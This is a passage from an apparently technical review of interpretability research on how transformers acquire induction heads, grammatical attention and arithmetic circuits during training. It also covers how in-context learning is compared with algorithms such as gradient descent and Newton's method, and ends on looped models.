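*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It identified induction heads by showing the models a sequence of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of common phrases could not help. It also tracked the in-context learning score (the gap between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens).

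This gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell unusually fast, which made a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

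The models' mistakes changed too. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions improved for the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times, but got worse for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head should cause this error, unlike a general improvement in language ability.

Still, the fact that induction heads form when in-context learning improves doesn't prove that they cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, and in most of their experiments the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order. The models might also have learned at that point to make their layers work together, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads.

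To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In this "smeared key" design, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key for "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" without using an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement, this change should make one-layer models improve too and might make deeper models improve sooner, and it did both.

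Ablations gave the most direct evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Results for small models with MLPs supported the same conclusion but were harder to interpret, and there were no ablations for the largest models.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on correlations and on examples of heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that copies random sequences also attends to the matching word when a text repeats a sentence in another language. Another handles lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, whereas a head that ignored the type would place about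 25% there. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a wider role, but a few selected heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

### One drop from three parts

Induction heads depend on several steps, each of little use without the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this interdependence explains why the heads appear so suddenly.

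They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on short sequences. Each sequence showed two labelled handwritten characters, then repeated one of them, and the network had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could not memorise them. For a long time it split its guesses between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Because the loss itself dropped, the change did not come from pass-or-fail scoring.

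The researchers mainly used "clamping", which means fixing chosen activations throughout training at the values they would have if one part of the mechanism already worked. The rest of the network learns with those values in place, so clamping shows how one part's progress affects the learning of the others. Ordinary ablations at a checkpoint show only what the network uses at that moment.

Adding a third weight to the two-weight linear network shows what clamping can reveal. If the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ must multiply to 1, gradient descent changes the first at the rate

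$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

Small starting weights again produce a long plateau. If we fix $b$ and $c$ at 1, however, the rate becomes $1-a$, so learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

Singh and colleagues kept a single induction head active and clamped different parts of the mechanism:

| Parts fixed in working form | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
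| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Still a sudden drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth fall |
| Previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth fall |

They concluded that three parts interact to produce the drop: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the repeated character to the earlier one, and copying the label. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Each part forms smoothly only when the other two are in place. In an ordinary run the parts slow each other's formation, so the drop can be sudden without any sudden change in how the network learns.

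This also explained two kinds of delay. Having more characters to tell apart slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while having more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes postponed the drop in the full network's loss, so the loss curve alone would not have shown which part was responsible.

The same networks illustrate a weakness of ablation. All the heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy by itself, and the others together did about as well. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any one of the others had almost no effect. Someone who removed heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

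### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

Clamping requires a detailed account of the mechanism. Without one, researchers can add a term to the loss that encourages or discourages an internal pattern. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words.

Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another may connect it with "builds". Chen and colleagues measured how often such heads pointed to the word that a grammatical analysis would choose. They tested the model's grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable.

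In runs with three seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Attention to grammatical relations rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The model's grammar scores began to rise soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. This order suggests that the model needs the attention pattern before it can make grammatical judgements, but the two could develop independently at different speeds.

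The researchers therefore rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps, when guessing would give 50% on the grammar test:

| Attention to grammatical relations | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

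The long penalty prevented the sharp rise in grammar scores, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar. That conclusion is too strong, because the score fell only from 74% to 67%, and they acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty may also have harmed the model in other ways, because it discourages every head, including those that don't analyse grammar, from attending to some of the most informative words in the sentence.

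Rewarding the pattern made the model improve faster at first, but it ended up with the highest loss of the four, so more of an interpretable pattern is not always better. When the researchers penalised the pattern throughout training, a different drop in the loss appeared earlier, at around step 6,000. They suggest that the model was learning another strategy that normally competes with grammatical attention. Penalising the pattern only briefly seemed to give the model some of the benefit of both strategies, although its advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models.

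### Jumps that depend on the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number and gets a point only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right is $p$, and errors are independent, it scores a point with probability $p^{10}$:

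| Chance of getting a digit right | Whole number right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column improves steadily, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will probably score zero on 100 questions.

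Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-3 models multiplied and added numbers. Counting wrong digits made the jumps smooth, and larger test sets showed that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent were found using two all-or-nothing scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the right option first.

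This correction was useful, but it does not explain every case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps across BIG-Bench. Their measure divides the total change in score by the median step between models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, although the last step is obviously a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which it says changing the score does not remove the discontinuity.

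Other studies used continuous scores from the start. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two collections of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve only after the model's general loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared how well models with different random seeds added numbers of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two groups, even when scored by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Apparently, only some runs had learned a procedure that works on those numbers.

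*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and treats their agreement as evidence of a real reorganisation. This makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of one measure. But these measures mostly describe the text a model produces, so one change in that text could shift them all without showing what happened inside the model.

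### Jumps that averages conceal

A smooth loss curve can also be misleading, because a model's average loss will fall smoothly if it learns a thousand small skills abruptly but at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by splitting up the loss in two ways.

They first followed the loss on each example separately. But one example may need several skills, so they also divided each change in its loss among directions in the space of weights. Their method, POLCA, estimates the contribution of a direction $b$ to the change in loss on example $x$ as roughly

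$$\langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle.$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss on that example rises in the direction $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. If the slope is 2 and the weights moved by −0.1, the movement lowered the loss by about 0.2. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss over the training data curves most sharply, and recalculates them during training. It then groups examples whose loss changed in a similar way along the same direction.

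The clearest test was a three-layer transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. Grouping individual digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the thousands, hundreds, tens and units, but not the digits that require carrying a one. Only about half the digits in the group with the most carries needed one, compared with 97% in a group found by POLCA. This result is more interesting than separating digits by position, because carrying is an intermediate step of the addition taught in school. On English text, the groups included the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

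This still doesn't show how the network carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not change the weights along the "carrying" direction to see whether only carrying would fail. For each direction, they also left out the examples whose loss had risen along it, about half of the total.

Their definition of a breakthrough, the point where a curve bends most sharply, is also broad, because even a gradual curve has such a point. The results are therefore stronger evidence that related examples improve together at particular times than that each improvement is sudden. So far, the researchers have applied the method only to small models, with measurements every 20 steps.

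### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Another way to find changes without choosing a skill in advance is to track the local learning coefficient (how precisely the weights have to be set). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) for a two-layer language model without MLPs. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off, then used other measurements to find what the model learned in each stage.

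The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, and then longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads. One would expect this order, since induction heads match against the output of previous-token heads.

In a follow-up, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues calculated the coefficient for one head at a time, holding the rest of the weights fixed. Heads with similar functions had similar curves over training, which helped sort the heads into types, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that store common phrases. The researchers also varied the data, for example by using computer code to see which heads specialised in it.

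Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to decide when to look and which heads to compare, but they needed the other measurements, such as tests on repeated random tokens, to identify what a head was doing.

### New heads in old roles

Once a mechanism has formed, the parts that carry it out may change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks included a reused one, naming the other person in a sentence, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

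At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They also scored the heads in each circuit for known roles. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, which agrees with the earlier findings. The heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the naming task.

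After that, some heads gradually lost their functions, but the models did not get worse. In the task about years, for example, the total activity of heads that promote the next item in a series declined. Tigges and colleagues found that in the naming task other heads could take over a role while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The circuits also changed in size. Those in larger models were more stable, though parts could shift substantially even late in training.

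This supports the distinction between an algorithm and its implementation, but the description of the algorithm is coarse, specifying only that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. Two circuits could fit that description and still represent the names differently. The missing 20% of performance might also come from a mechanism that changed.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in all the versions of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model it examined, which were trained with different random seeds.

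A head can also change how it contributes to the same ability. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning might change while their score for it stayed constant. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives evidence of such a change. It compares induction heads with "function vector" heads, which use the examples in a prompt to form a compact representation of the task, such as translating into French.

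When the model learned a task from a few examples, removing the function vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Many of the function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so a researcher who labeled them at an early checkpoint and kept the label would misdescribe the finished model. These results disagree with the earlier work partly because that work tested how much better the model predicted late tokens than early ones, rather than how well it learned a task from examples.

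### Following one feature from checkpoint to checkpoint

Attention heads are easy to track through training because the third head in layer five, for example, is always the same set of parameters. Features are harder to track because sparse autoencoders fitted separately to each checkpoint produce lists of features with no shared numbering, so someone has to decide which features correspond.

The obvious way to match features across checkpoints is to compare their directions. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) at one checkpoint and the closest candidate at the next points along (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, which doesn't settle whether the feature rotated or disappeared while a related one took its place. Comparing the texts that activate the two features helps, but a feature can keep responding to the same texts while its effect on the output changes.

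Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can produce different feature lists for the same checkpoint, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failure modes. A sensible control is to fit several autoencoders to one checkpoint and measure how well their features match. A mismatch between checkpoints suggests a change in the network only if it is clearly larger than the mismatch within one checkpoint.

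Researchers can also train a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several checkpoints and gives each feature its own direction at each checkpoint. This avoids having to match lists afterwards, but it assumes that a feature keeps its identity, because each feature's activation value is shared by all the checkpoints. Whichever method they use, researchers can intervene on the matched features at both checkpoints and check whether the effects on the output agree.

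### Predictions made in advance

Nearly all of these studies explain changes that researchers already knew about. Researchers must know what a part of a mechanism does when it works before they can clamp it. Tigges and colleagues looked for roles that others had first discovered in finished models. POLCA compares loss curves from the whole training run and discards directions that did not lower the loss by the end, so it could not have sorted the examples halfway through training.

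The smeared-key experiment comes closest to a real prediction. The hypothesis it tested implied that one-layer models with the new design would show a jump that ordinary one-layer models do not, and they did. But the prediction was about a different architecture rather than when an ordinary run would change.

To predict a change during a run, researchers would have to use only the checkpoints available so far. They would have to state beforehand which behaviour will change, within what range of training steps, and what threshold counts as success. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a claimed new ability is more convincing if it survives changes to the score, data selection and prompt. The forecast would also have to be correct in new runs, including some where the change never happens. The warning sign that Mehendale and Chopra tested for grokking did not meet this last requirement,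 because it rose in networks that never grokked.

A method that examines a network's internals should also predict better than a simple extrapolation from earlier runs. This is hard for induction heads, because results from other models are enough to guess that the next one will form them after a few billion tokens.

The three parts of the induction mechanism suggest a better test. Singh and colleagues found that each part forms much faster when the others are already in place, and they propose using these shorter training runs to predict what a full network will do. Researchers could measure how much a larger set of labels slows copying, then predict the delay in the full network before training it. This requires knowing the parts of the mechanism in advance, which researchers would not know for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

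## Comparing a model's layers with the steps of known algorithms

Many algorithms improve an answer step by step. A transformer also works in steps, with each layer adding to the residual stream. If a model runs such an algorithm while it processes an input, its predictions after each layer should match the algorithm's after some number of steps. Researchers have tested this mostly on in-context learning, where the whole algorithm would have to run in one pass through fixed weights.

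### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

The standard test task is linear regression. A prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input. The weights in this sum, $w$, change with every prompt, so the model has to work them out from the pairs.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that each layer performs a step of gradient descent on $w$. In the model, $w$ exists only implicitly, in the activations. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ on $N$ pairs leads to this prediction for a new input $x$:

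$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

An attention head can compute this sum directly if it uses the new input as the query, the earlier inputs as keys, and their outputs as values. Suppose the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the new input is 4, and $\eta$ is 0.2. One step of gradient descent moves $w$ from 0 to 1.5, which predicts 6. The attention head multiplies 4 by 1 and by 2 to get scores of 4 and 8, adds 4 × 3 and 8 × 6 to get 60, and multiplies by 0.1, which also gives 6. The right answer is 12, so gradient descent would need more steps to reach it.

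The construction is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the usual conversion of scores into shares that add up to 1. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would find them. They trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs, and its weights nearly matched the constructed ones, apart from a difference in scale.

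Similar predictions could come from different algorithms, so they ran further tests. The trained layer made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs outside the training range, where both did badly. Averaging the trained and constructed weights did not raise the loss. Applying the layer repeatedly, with a smaller step size, reduced the loss just as repeated gradient descent did. These results are strong evidence that a single trained linear layer implements gradient descent.

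Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that directions with a lot of variation dominate less. They had to tune ten numbers to match a five-layer network, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. The evidence for a specific algorithm is therefore weaker for deeper networks than for one layer.

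### Why the speed of convergence matters

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a more standard transformer, with 12 layers and ordinary attention. Each input had 20 numbers, and a prompt contained up to 40 input-output pairs. They froze the trained model and fitted a new readout to each layer to get a prediction from it. They then found how many steps of a candidate algorithm produced errors most similar to each layer's.

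Their main alternative to gradient descent was iterative Newton. If each input is a single number, the best weight is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by $s$, the sum of the squares $x^2$. Iterative Newton avoids the division by improving an estimate $m$ of $1/s$:

$$m \leftarrow m(2 - sm).$$

With larger inputs, $s$ and $m$ are matrices, but the rule is the same.

For the single pair $x = 2$, $y = 6$, we have $s = 4$, and the right weight is 12/4 = 3. If $m$ starts at 0.125, the first estimate of the weight is 12 × 0.125 = 1.5. The table compares this method with gradient descent that starts from zero and halves the remaining error at each step.

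| Newton steps | Estimated weight | Gradient descent steps to the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.988 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.99995 | 16 |

Both methods pass through the same estimates on the way to 3, so a single layer's prediction could match either. They differ in how quickly the error shrinks over several layers. Each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor, while each Newton step squares the error as a fraction of the answer, so each Newton step matches twice as many gradient descent steps as the previous one.

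In the trained transformer, each layer from about the third to the ninth advanced by roughly three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. A model that performed one step of plain gradient descent per layer could not progress this fast.

Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving the inputs a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent then needs a step size below 0.02 to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, so the error in the shallow directions shrinks by less than 2% per step. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer matched about 21 Newton steps, as it had on the easier data.

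Even so, Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that takes account of how the slope of the loss changes. They did not conclude that it runs iterative Newton, because each layer also corresponded to a constant number of steps of BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached similar speeds by approximating the inverse implicitly, so the two proposals are closer than their names suggest.

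The speed of convergence also does not show what happens within a layer. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang et al., 2024) describes a family of methods that raise the remaining error to a chosen power at each step. Three Newton steps square the error three times, raising it to the eighth power. One step of the eighth-order method gives exactly the same result without the two intermediate estimates. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform iterative Newton at one step per layer, but their trained model converged about three times as fast, so it was not simply following that construction.

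An intervention could distinguish the main candidates. Gradient descent computes its next estimate of the weight from the current estimate, whereas iterative Newton updates $m$ and recalculates the weight from it. Suppose both have reached 2.25 and someone changes this estimate to 2.4. Gradient descent's next estimate is then 2.7 instead of 2.63. Newton's next estimate is 2.81 with or without the change, because the change does not affect $m$.

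### A hidden process and five candidate algorithms

Linear regression is an artificial task, studied in small transformers trained only to do it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for algorithms in general-purpose language models, using sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state is hidden from observers. For example, someone might repeatedly flip one of two biased coins, occasionally switching to the other. An observer sees only heads and tails, and has to estimate which coin is in use to predict the next flip.

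Dai and colleagues used processes with four hidden states. They varied how randomly the state changed (five levels), how randomly it produced symbols (five levels), and the number of different symbols (2, 4 or 8), which gave 75 settings. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. The models had no special training for the task.

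They compared the models' predictions with those of several algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Knows the true probabilities and updates the chance of each hidden state after every symbol |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of the hidden process from the sequence |
| Spectral | Counts single symbols, pairs and triples, and uses the counts to update an estimate of the hidden state |
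| Linear n-gram | Learns how much each of the last *n* symbols, taken separately, favours each next symbol |
| Non-linear n-gram | Learns what tends to follow each combination of the last *n* symbols |

The oracle is a benchmark because it uses the true probabilities, which a model does not have in advance. In most settings, the language models' predictions approached the oracle's as the sequences grew longer. But no algorithm matched the models in every setting and at every length. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, which, unlike the models, did well on short sequences.

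They then proved that a transformer could implement each of the other three, which does not help to choose between them. They got clearer evidence from a one-layer transformer that they trained on a single hidden process. It attended mainly to recent symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. However, its task was easier than that of the language models, because it could memorise the probabilities of its one process during training.

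### Information that a model holds but does not use

To look inside a language model, Dai and colleagues combined probes with interventions. They applied the method mainly to Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers:

1. They ran a candidate algorithm on the same sequence as the model and recorded its internal estimate after each symbol.
2. They used PCA to reduce a layer's activations to a few directions, and trained a linear probe to predict the algorithm's estimate from them.
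3. They took a second sequence that led the algorithm to a different estimate, and changed the model's activations on the first sequence to match.
4. They checked whether the model's next prediction moved to what the algorithm would predict from the new estimate.

They made the change in step 3 in three ways: replacing the whole residual stream at the current position, replacing only the main PCA directions, or making the smallest change that would switch the probe's output to the other estimate.

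The probe and intervention results often differed. In one setting, the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so good predictions required evidence from far back in the sequence. Probes could read the oracle's estimate from the first three layers, but interventions there failed, even when they replaced the whole residual stream at that position. Later layers presumably gathered the evidence again from earlier positions, which the interventions had not changed. OLMo-2-1B, which performed worse on the task, also contained a readable estimate, but interventions on it failed completely.

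Comparing the candidate algorithms' behaviour with the model's ruled out Baum–Welch, but comparing internal states ruled out much less, because the model's activations contained several algorithms' estimates at once. For example, probes could easily read the prediction of a bigram model, which uses only the latest symbol, in every setting examined closely. Interventions showed that this prediction had almost no effect on the model's output when the symbols were noisy. When the latest symbol nearly determined the hidden state, the prediction steered the output almost as well as the oracle's estimate did.

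The n-gram estimates had a stronger effect than the bigram or spectral ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models rely on a limited window of recent symbols and learn from it by something like gradient descent, rather than making the best possible inference. The interventions support the claim about the window better than the claim about gradient descent, because they show that an estimate based on a few recent symbols affects the prediction, but not how the model learned what those symbols imply. The easier setting is also a poor test because several algorithms make nearly the same predictions there.

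### Two accounts of addition

Small networks that do modular addition place numbers on circles. Researchers also disagree about whether language models do ordinary addition this way.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They studied Llama3-8B in the most detail, along with Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron supports both 158 and 168. Another rule has to separate them, and the right answer scores highest because the most rules support it.

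They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types and then tested the types by ablation. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Doing so had the same effect at earlier checkpoints, and the rules accumulated gradually without replacing an earlier method.

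The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The mistakes were therefore not due to a lack of rules.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama3.1-8B. The models correctly added two numbers below 100 in 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of cases, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape they call a helix. The number 37, for example, is at 7 on the circle of ten and at 2 on the circle of five.

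To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activations for one of the two numbers with the helix's approximation for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely. They also found that attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

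Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step in which the model would combine the two angles using trigonometric identities. That step would help distinguish the Clock from the Pizza algorithm, which also produces waves in the sum but computes them differently. They accept that the models might use other methods besides the Clock.

### What the 2026 studies add

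The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 4 is a rule of thumb on one account and part of the circle of ten on the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence for this overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in layer 18 respond periodically, at intervals such as 2, 5 or 10. Each neuron also writes to the circle with the same period, and the contributions of neurons that share a period add up to an arrow that points to the right place on their circle.

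Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. So the model's addition depends on many small, specialised contributions, but together they compute a definite intermediate result.

This does not settle whether the model uses trigonometric identities. Llama's MLPs can do the multiplication that the identities require, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. When the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a factor that depended on one number by a factor that depended on the other. In ordinary addition, both factors depended on both numbers.

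The calendar questions also show that a readable structure can mislead. Llama places the months on a circle, which is readable where the prompt names the month, but it does not do the addition on that circle. To answer "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from calendar questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

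Language models may not all add in the same way, and the account based on circles may not apply to all of them. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping only the directions most closely aligned with such waves had 84% of the full effect on answers in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, how text is split into tokens determines whether the circles emerge. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation depends on the optimiser.

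Models that write an answer digit by digit, starting from the left, also have to handle carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. In a smaller example, 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The columns to its right add 14 tens and 11 units, or 1.51 hundreds, so the model should carry 1 and write 6.

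Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a noisy, continuous estimate of this 1.51 and rounds it down. If so, most of its mistakes should occur when the estimate is close to a whole number, such as 1.98 or 2.02, and should be off by one. Its errors followed this pattern. Probes could often read the correct digit from the final layer even when the model wrote a wrong one. But a probe might combine the column sum and the carry more accurately than the model does, so this result does not show that the model had worked out the digit and ignored it.

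### Reading a middle layer in output terms

Researchers can also track how an answer develops across layers without training a probe. The logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final output weights directly to the residual stream after a middle layer. This gives a score for every possible next token. Nikankin and colleagues applied the same idea to single neurons to see which answers each one made more likely.

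The logit lens can mislead because middle layers may hold information in a form that the output weights don't use. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and the output weights used only the first. The states (3, 5) and (3, −2) would then look identical through the lens, though a later layer could treat them differently. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons responding to only one of the two numbers in an arithmetic problem often wrote information for later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. Llama's month calculation poses a related problem, because after layer 18 the model has an answer as the number 14, and someone looking for the names of months would conclude that it had not yet worked anything out.

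Fitting a new readout to each layer, as Fu and colleagues did, can recover information in other forms. But the new readout is a probe, so it may pick up information that the model never uses.

Juan and colleagues measured information that the output weights don't use directly in Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in a late layer that control the answer to an arithmetic problem. The output weights use nine of these directions to choose the next digit, and the other 13 have no direct influence on that choice. The researchers then took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and copied only the coordinates along those 13 directions from one run to the other. The model still wrote the shared first digit, with an average probability of 0.965, and in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to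 match the other answer. At that layer, the logit lens would have shown the first digit but not the second.

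## Models that repeat a block: paths that settle, circle or drift

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, apply one block of layers to an internal state many times before producing an output. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, so nothing in the design makes two layers carry out the same kind of step. An iterative algorithm also repeats one step, and researchers can plot a looped model's state after each repeat and look for such an algorithm in the path it takes.

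### One block, many repeats

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers turn the final state into a prediction, so 32 repeats give 132 layers in total. The state starts as random numbers, and the block receives the encoded text again at every repeat. The researchers varied the number of repeats randomly during training, so the model had to learn to give a usable answer after few repeats or many.

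Geiping and colleagues compare this design to gradient descent, which also starts anywhere and applies one simple operation repeatedly. An even simpler comparison is the ancient method for finding the square root of $a$:

$$x \leftarrow \tfrac12\left(x + \frac{a}{x}\right).$$

For $a = 9$, starting from 1 gives 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001, while starting from 10 gives 5.45, 3.55, 3.04 and 3.0003. Both paths settle at 3, the fixed point. The rule needs the 9 at every step, just as Huginn's block needs the text.

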